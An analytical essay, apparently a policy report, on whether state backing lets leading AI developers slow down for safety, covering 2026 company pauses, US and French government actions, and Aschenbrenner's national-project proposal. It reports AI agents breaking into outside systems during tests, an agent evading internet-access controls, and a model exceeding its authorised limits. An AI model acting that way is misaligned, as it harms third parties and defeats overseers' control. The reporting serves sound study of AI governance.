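Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires of itself as its models become more capable, in the same month that it first had Mythos-class models. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped that promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

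Amodei had already made the general argument in an early 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months, a quarter of its lead, on safety. A quarter of the average seven-month lead over China would be about seven and a half weeks, and a quarter of a seven-week lead over another American company would be less than two weeks.

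The new policy supports the case for state backing in one respect, because it makes a frontier developer's willingness to pause depend on being ahead. But first place has typically lasted for weeks, so a developer could go for years without a lead it considered significant. If two developers were level and both followed such a rule, neither would pause.

Amodei has since described a different condition for stopping, one that doesn't mention a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would realize this in time, or why it would then stop.

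### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be taking an isolated cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper for Forethought, lists other such incidents from that summer: OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved towards them.

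OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how models it was preparing to release went two weeks without reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. On 7 September Astra tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI was therefore roughly level with its nearest rival at the time of the pause, and returned to full speed within weeks.

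Anthropic also paused some of its work that month, after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it published this account.

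OpenAI's second pause covered more of its work. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training of its most capable models and any testing or internal use that gave those models access to tools. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

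By then OpenAI had lost first place on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by 29 September Opus 5.5 and another new Anthropic model were first and second. So OpenAI made its broadest pause, and cancelled a release that might have won back first place, just as it fell behind. A developer that slowed down only when it had a comfortable lead would have gone ahead with the release.

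The interruption didn't delay OpenAI for long. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November. That was at most two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and concludes that a steadier pace might not have been slower overall. If so, even a developer without a lead has a selfish reason for caution, because accidents slow it down. The argument is weaker for rare accidents. If a shortcut saves a month but has a 10 percent chance of causing a three-month pause, the expected delay is only about nine days, so a developer that cares only about speed would still take it.

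### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down. One reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He did not cite Anthropic having time to spare as a reason.

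He also argues that slack is more useful than it used to be. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can act on their own and sometimes deceive people, so researchers can study the problem directly. By this account, OpenAI, which had the longest lead on record with GPT-4, could have learned much less from a delay at that time than a leader could in 2026.

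Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The longest any model has led Epoch's index is about a year, and his plan doesn't rely on one developer's lead to provide the time. In the first step, each company gives outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own, but the access shows outsiders what a company is doing and takes little time. The steps that would limit the speed of development require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments.

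The lead over China also limits the plan. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that if American companies slowed down by more than that lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious national security risk. He wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he expects the danger within a year, so most of the extra room to slow down would come after the period when he wants it.

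In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made this appeal. This fits the idea that a leader can be careful without falling behind, but it also fits self-interest, since a limit that binds every company makes it harder for followers to catch up.

Rivals also supported the appeal, so being ahead doesn't fully explain it either. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as agreeing with Amodei and adding that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Those weeks followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators full access. By December, however, thezvi judged that neither company had done so, because both had trade secrets to protect.

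### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Anthropic eventually slowed some development on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

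Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it stopped using that model for research on future models, except for safety work.

Anthropic was at or near the front when it decided on the delay. It had held the top two places on the Intelligence Index at the end of September, and OpenAI had just shelved its own next release. Alberto wrote in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that other companies would struggle to catch up with these two. If Anthropic agreed, OpenAI's decision to shelve its release may have made the delay easier to accept. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on a separate Artificial Analysis index for coding agents.

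Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. By those figures, the delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The median model has stayed on top of Epoch's index for slightly more than six weeks.

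The six-week delay may set back dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which gave a median estimate of two to three days gained. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can improve its methods and then train a better model than it would have trained in November.

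| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every frontier developer | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row is a rule that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. The figures are medians of very wide ranges and assume that the wait applies repeatedly as models improve. They still suggest that the 14-day wait slows dangerous capabilities more than the six-week delay that made the headlines, because it directly delays the use of AI to build better AI. The six weeks could be worth more than two or three days if Anthropic uses them to fix a serious weakness in its security or alignment, a benefit that the forecast of capabilities doesn't count.

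Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay amounts to much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7 percent on the day the delay became news, though a stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy.

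The same article contains good evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft in its 26 October prospectus, the legal document for investors. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

Protecting model weights is an unusual kind of safety spending because it also protects the developer's lead. If a rival stole a finished model, Anthropic would lose both its advantage and its control over who could use the model. Even a company that cared only about staying ahead might therefore accept a short delay to secure its weights. The alignment work and the hold on releases are better evidence that Anthropic was willing to give something up for safety.

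### How much slack China leaves

If all American developers slowed down together, how much they could slow down would depend on their lead over China. Parrack thinks the usual estimate of a few months understates that lead, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On those assumptions, it could match the Chinese developer's pace with about 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety and customers. It could also let China catch up in capability and then pull ahead again.

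This kind of slack wouldn't help a single champion with an American rival of similar size, because the rival could put all its compute into going faster. The slack also depends on security. Parrack warns that if China could steal model weights or research secrets, it might erase much or all of the American lead overnight.

ChinaTalk agrees that restricting the compute or methods of American developers would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally less capability.

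Lifland doubts that any of this is enough. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would use the lead as advocates of state backing propose, by going as slowly as possible without losing. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. A lead like the present one could be enough if researchers need six months, but even doubling or tripling it would change little if they need ten years.

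### Leads, incidents and the developer's character

If being ahead makes developers cautious, we would expect them to slow down when they are furthest ahead and speed up when a rival gets close. If accidents make them cautious, we would expect them to slow down after accidents, whatever their position.

| Episode in 2026 | Position at the time | What stopped, and for how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
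| Anthropic, February to June | Several months ahead, by its own estimate | General release of Mythos, about four months | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, August | Roughly level with Anthropic | Some training, two weeks or a little longer | Safety controls, after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Roughly level with OpenAI | Higher-risk training environments, several weeks | Security and alignment, after its models' break-ins |
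| OpenAI, September | Behind Anthropic's newest models | Most work on its best models; newer models were out within two months | An agent that evaded internet controls, and a model that exceeded its limits |
| Anthropic, from November | At or near the front | Pretraining of its next model, at least six weeks | Security and alignment |

Accidents seem to explain the three middle episodes better than leads do, since each episode followed a specific failure and none coincided with a clear lead. Similarly, NASA stopped crewed flights after the Apollo fire without knowing whether it was ahead. Fear of legal liability may have contributed, since OpenAI's agents had intruded on outside organisations that might sue. But a company that is behind can be sued just as easily, so liability doesn't support the idea that leads were responsible.

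The first and last episodes fit the claim better. Anthropic was ahead or nearly ahead, no accident forced it to act, and by Amodei's account it gave up part of its lead. But the November delay followed a summer of accidents across the industry, which were one of the two reasons he had given for slowing down.

Both episodes also come from one company, Anthropic, whose founders set it up to show that a developer could be careful and still succeed. Its conduct may therefore reflect who runs it more than its position relative to competitors. Amodei sees a conflict in this strategy, because a careful company has more influence on others when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has given up some of its lead at least once, but a sponsor that backed a different leader could not assume that company would do the same.

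## What governments asked of the AI developers they backed

No government has yet backed a leading AI developer against all its rivals. The closest cases are the United States, which has helped several frontier developers at once, and France, which has favoured a company that was well behind the leaders. What these governments wanted from the companies they helped is evidence about whether a government would let the developer it backs slow down, which is the last step in the argument that state backing buys time for safety.

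### What the United States has given

Much of the US government's help has been with land, power and permits. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) warned in his last week as president that the country couldn't take its lead in AI for granted. His order directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites to companies that would build very large data centres at their own expense, and called for evaluations of the national-security implications of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order, including the call for evaluations, about six months later, in July 2025. His replacement order sped up environmental reviews and permits for large data centres and allowed for federal loans, grants and tax incentives for them.

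Any company with a large enough project can apply for this help. Some of it has reached particular companies indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had already agreed to buy for its data centres. The clearest sign of favour to one frontier developer was the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on data centres. Trump announced it at the White House on his second day in office and offered emergency declarations to help with the power supply, but the money was private.

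The government has also bought AI services. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That November, Altman said OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The full $200 million would be about 1 percent of a year's revenue at that rate and about a seven-thousandth of the commitments.

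The federal government doesn't appear to have bought shares in any of these four companies or guaranteed their debts. Its help was too small and too evenly spread to have widened any company's lead much. Because it used these companies as suppliers and didn't back any of them as a national champion, what it asked of them is only indirect evidence of what it would ask of a champion.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

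OpenAI came close to asking for a guarantee in November 2025. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's spending on chips. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier developers, and if one failed, others would take its place. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres and that governments shouldn't pick winners or losers, but that the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. In October, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres and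 servers. With the credit, OpenAI or any competitor that built the same thing would save $3.5 billion on $10 billion of eligible spending.

Sacks's argument holds only while the developers are replaceable. If the government merged them into one company, or let one get so far ahead that the armed forces depended on it, no other company could replace it if it failed. A promise not to rescue it would be hard to believe, and lenders would treat it as protected without a written guarantee, as they do with some banks. The refusal of November 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat a company it could not replace. The dispute was about who should bear a financial risk, and safety conditions played little part in it.

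### The Department of War's strategy

What the US government wants is clearest in the AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

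The strategy turns this ranking into procedures. Seven leading projects must report monthly on how fast they deploy AI, and the department ranks its other AI work by speed and impact. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas with obstacles to remove.

The most important demand on the companies that supply the models is that the department be able to deploy their latest versions within 30 days of public release. Hegseth makes this a primary criterion for buying models, along with "objectivity", by which he means that a model answers truthfully without ideological adjustments. The strategy sets no comparable criterion for safety.

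The 30 days begin when a model is released, so the rule wouldn't have penalised Anthropic for keeping Mythos from the public for four months. It puts more pressure on the department's own checks. If those take six weeks, for example, officials have to start them before release or cut them short. The strategy also calls for systems whose components the department can easily swap. That protects it from depending on a single supplier, but it also means a company that pauses for long could lose its place to a competitor with a newer model.

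The department is one of the likeliest sponsors of an American champion, and it has put in writing that it would rather accept imperfect alignment than be slow. That sentence may mean less than it seems to, because the strategy doesn't define alignment and governs how the military adopts AI, not how companies train it. Newer models may also be more reliable than the ones they replace, so frequent updates could make some uses safer. But the department also says the armed forces must build on their lead over adversaries, while the case for backing requires a sponsor that is willing to give up part of a lead.

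### The quarrel with Anthropic

The same strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. By then the Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic about this for months. According to the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special policy for government users, and in September insisted that it be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

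Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights. The Pentagon argued that private vendors shouldn't dictate how the military uses a tool it has acquired. Both arguments are serious, because a company knows better than its customers where its product fails, but voters can't remove its executives if they dislike the limits it sets on national defence.

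Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that on 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label governments had historically kept for foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

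The department used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged their use in separate courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and ruled on 27 August that it was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. An internal memorandum had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. Mondaq reports that the court also considered the department's risk assessment to rest on a basic misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology works, which the company could easily have corrected if asked.

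That ruling didn't restore Anthropic as a supplier. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* notes that the department was free to choose other companies and planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, by two votes to one. The majority thought the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"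 as this kind of risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

The ruling therefore lets the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but doesn't stop other agencies from using Anthropic's products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

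### Limits on use and the pace of development

Anthropic's two restrictions concern what customers do with a finished model, so this dispute doesn't prove that the American government punishes caution in developing one. The company could keep both restrictions and still develop as fast as possible, or drop both and pause for a year. Neither side argued in court about how quickly Anthropic trained its models or how long it tested them.

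Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million after refusing this sponsor, and warned that the designation could cost it billions in business and reputation. A champion that relied on the state for its compute would have far more to lose, and could expect similar treatment if it refused to deliver a model on time. If the law depends on what a supplier does and not on why, as the appeals court's reasoning suggests, safety concerns might be no defence for a supplier that withheld an update. The judges were considering a built-in restriction, however, and a court might treat a delay differently.

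The timing counts against the expectation that a state will support whichever developer is ahead. The designation came in the same month that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, which by its own estimate gave it a lead of several months. The government was trying to cut off a probable leader from military business while its competitors kept theirs. Anthropic still had the two highest-ranked models on one index at the end of September, so it evidently didn't need military contracts to stay ahead.

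The president later accepted a limit that resembles one of Anthropic's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump has told the government to use for AI.) If Bessent's account is right, the administration objected more to a company setting the limit than to the limit itself. A state-backed developer that wanted to pause might meet the same objection, even from officials who thought a pause was sensible.

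### Government testing of models

American officials began testing frontier models before they began arguing about the terms of use. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government's new AI Safety Institute access to major models before and after release. American and British testers examined OpenAI's o1 before it came out that December. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but kept the voluntary testing. The testing helps a careful developer, because government experts can look for dangers involving classified knowledge that a company's staff don't have. But the agreements gave the testers no power to stop a release.

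By September 2026 the White House also had a framework for reviewing frontier models, which it hadn't published. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked the White House to publish it and argued that the review of these models needs public oversight. Security may justify keeping some of the tests secret. But if the framework sets conditions for releasing a model, secret conditions are easier to relax under pressure than the FDA's published conditions for vaccines were.

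### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with leaders of the chipmaker Nvidia and of five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Accord asks each company for four kinds of control:

1. Monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and safeguards against models hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
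2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with them.

The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The agreement is voluntary for now, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding".

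The Accord has two strengths. It covers models during training, when several of the summer's accidents happened, and it makes the same request of all the main American developers, so a company that complies doesn't fall behind one that is exempt. Its weakness is that nobody outside a company can stop it from going ahead. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intended. An auditor could find that every control works and still think the model is too dangerous to train further, and the Accord doesn't say what should happen then. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the Accord also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

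The Accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so it has no effect on the race in Gan's model. Trump had made clear that he didn't want a limit. By mid-September he had dismissed calls for guardrails and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and on the day of the signing he vowed never to stifle AI. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

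These positions are compatible, since Trump wanted companies to prevent accidents provided that doing so didn't slow them down. But the two aims conflict whenever a developer finds a problem it can't fix quickly. The previous week, OpenAI had stopped most work on its best models for this reason. Under the Accord, companies are asked to fix problems but are offered nothing if they fall behind while doing so.

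### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's AI policy. The force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due in early or mid-February 2027. The report will cover the risks of AI and standards for advanced models, but also the possible consequences of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

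The Force's first actions concerned accidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at its first formal meeting the Force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force also asked the president's scientific advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and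 the control of models.

Clayton described the government's role as "the cop on the beat". He said that companies are responsible if their products hack a website, and he used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. But in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he also said that the government should stay informed without "holding people back from making these developments".

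A duty to report accidents and pay for the damage would still make carelessness more expensive, which would give even a developer that cares only about profit some reason to test for longer. The effect depends on how likely the company is to be caught and how much it would have to pay. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a company $100 million in delayed sales and prevents an accident that has a 10 percent chance of happening. If the accident would cost the company $500 million, the testing saves $50 million on average and isn't worth doing. If liability raises that cost to $1.5 billion, the testing saves $150 million on average and is worth doing. The duty would work for accidents like those of 2026, but not for one so large that no company could pay for the damage.

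Michael's role creates a conflict of interest. He holds the office that the January strategy put in charge of the Barrier Removal Board, so he is supposed to clear obstacles to the military's use of AI while also designing the system for reporting AI failures. The planners of the Trinity test had a similar double responsibility. Michael's task is narrower, since he decides how companies report failures and not whether a test goes ahead. His knowledge of military AI may also be useful, but a reporting system produces bad news about products that his department wants quickly.

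Congress could tie backing to caution more directly. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. The bill would attach the kind of condition to state support that advocates of a champion have in mind, although it concerns reporting accidents rather than taking time to prevent them.

The other new unit is a Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, that is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports. If it prevents theft, it will help American developers keep their lead over foreign ones, but it asks nothing of them in return.

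### Talks with China

A sponsor could also give its developers more time by reaching an understanding with the rival state. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI.

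The channel wasn't working by the middle of November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites a Reuters report that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use their November talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and to share ways of testing advanced systems. In the week the article appeared, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had agreed to protect AI supply chains and act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

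An incident channel could reduce the danger that one government mistakes a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. Shared tests could eventually help each side check what the other is doing, which a mutual slowdown would require. But neither government has publicly offered to slow its developers down. Trump said at the November summit that "we have to be careful" with the technology, and VOA also reports that he opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it.

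### France and Mistral

France has come closer than the United States to choosing a national champion. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, develops general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, joined Mistral's first funding round that June, and President Emmanuel Macron later urged people to download Mistral's chatbot instead of OpenAI's.

In late 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding rules for general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI because the risk comes from how people apply it, not from the technology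 itself. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral and held shares in it, also campaigned against strict rules.

The reason Macron gave on 11 December, three days after negotiators agreed on the outline of the law, was more about competition. He complained that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent, and noted that Britain, which he considered level with France in AI, would have no such rules.

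France got only part of what it wanted. The final law requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from some of this. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. There is a code of practice, but developers use it to show that they comply with binding rules. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

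The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. In 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4 above the threshold and Mistral's models well below it. The strictest duties therefore fell first on the leading American developers, even though France had argued against binding duties for anyone.

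Mistral was behind the leading developers, so France had no lead to use for safety. The case is still relevant to other sponsors because it shows a government taking up the interests of a company it backs in a negotiation about safety rules. France asked for lighter rules while Mistral was trying to catch up. A government whose company was ahead might push less hard for lighter rules, or it might use the same argument to keep that lead.

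The EU rules survived because France couldn't write them without the agreement of other governments and the European Parliament, and because the European Commission, rather than France, enforces those for general-purpose models. The FDA was similarly separate from Operation Warp Speed. An American president who wanted to favour a company would face fewer obstacles, because the agencies that test its models are in the same executive branch as the departments that buy them.

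### Whether the sponsors rewarded speed or caution

To reward caution, a sponsor would have to make a developer better off for taking more time, or at least protect it from losing out. Asking a developer to be careful doesn't do this if the developer bears all the losses from the delay.

| Episode | What the government wanted | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Help with land, power and permits, 2025 | More data centres, sooner | Speed, for every developer |
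| The backstop dispute, November 2025 | No public liability for private debts | Neither |
| The Department of War's strategy, January 2026 | The newest models within 30 days of release | Speed of adoption |
| The dispute with Anthropic, 2026 | Any lawful use of a finished model | Neither speed nor caution in development, though it punished a limit on use |
| Voluntary testing and the Accord, 2024–26 | Checks on models and on companies' controls | Neither, though it asked for caution |
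| The Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Prompt reports and repairs after accidents | Caution, if penalties follow |
| France and Mistral, 2023 | Lighter rules for general-purpose models | Speed |

None of these governments offered a developer money, compute or protection for developing more slowly. The officials who asked for caution mostly had no means of enforcing it, while the department that awarded contracts made speed a condition of purchase. A leading developer backed by the same institutions would probably receive nonbinding requests for safety from one part of the government and deadlines from another.

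A defender of state backing could reply that the United States acted the way a sponsor with a narrow lead would. American developers were on average only seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so officials may have felt they had no time to spare for safety, and they might decide differently with a two-year lead. The evidence can't rule this out, because no sponsor of AI has had a lead that long. But the January 2026 strategy treats a lead as something to build on, and doesn't specify how large it would have to be before some of it could be used for safety.

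Governments also change. American voters gave Democrats new majorities in Congress in November 2026, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, was already calling for a pause in advanced AI development. A later sponsor might reward caution where this one rewarded speed. It could just as easily shift the other way, as happened when Trump revoked Biden's order. A developer that accepts backing for several years can't know whether its sponsor will favor caution or speed when it needs to stop.

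## Proposals for a single state-backed American project

State backing could go as far as a single national project that combines the leading American developers under government control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for such a project in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness.

### Aschenbrenner's case and the Commission's recommendation

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It wouldn't have to nationalise the AI companies. They might "voluntarily" merge, or form a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government. The government would then work with them much as the Defense Department works with Boeing. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers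 would move to a secure site.

He thinks American companies may want to use some of their lead to work on safety but would have to coordinate, because competition could push them all to race. A merger would remove that problem and leave only foreign rivals. He doubts that regulation could solve it, because he expects AI to improve so fast at the critical stage that the situation would change every week.

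Aschenbrenner imagines a project leader whose alignment tests give ambiguous results and who is considering a three-month delay to the next training run. The leader then receives intelligence that China has stolen the project's model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he is confident that startups would do worse. In his example, the lead that was supposed to allow the delay disappears when the project needs it.

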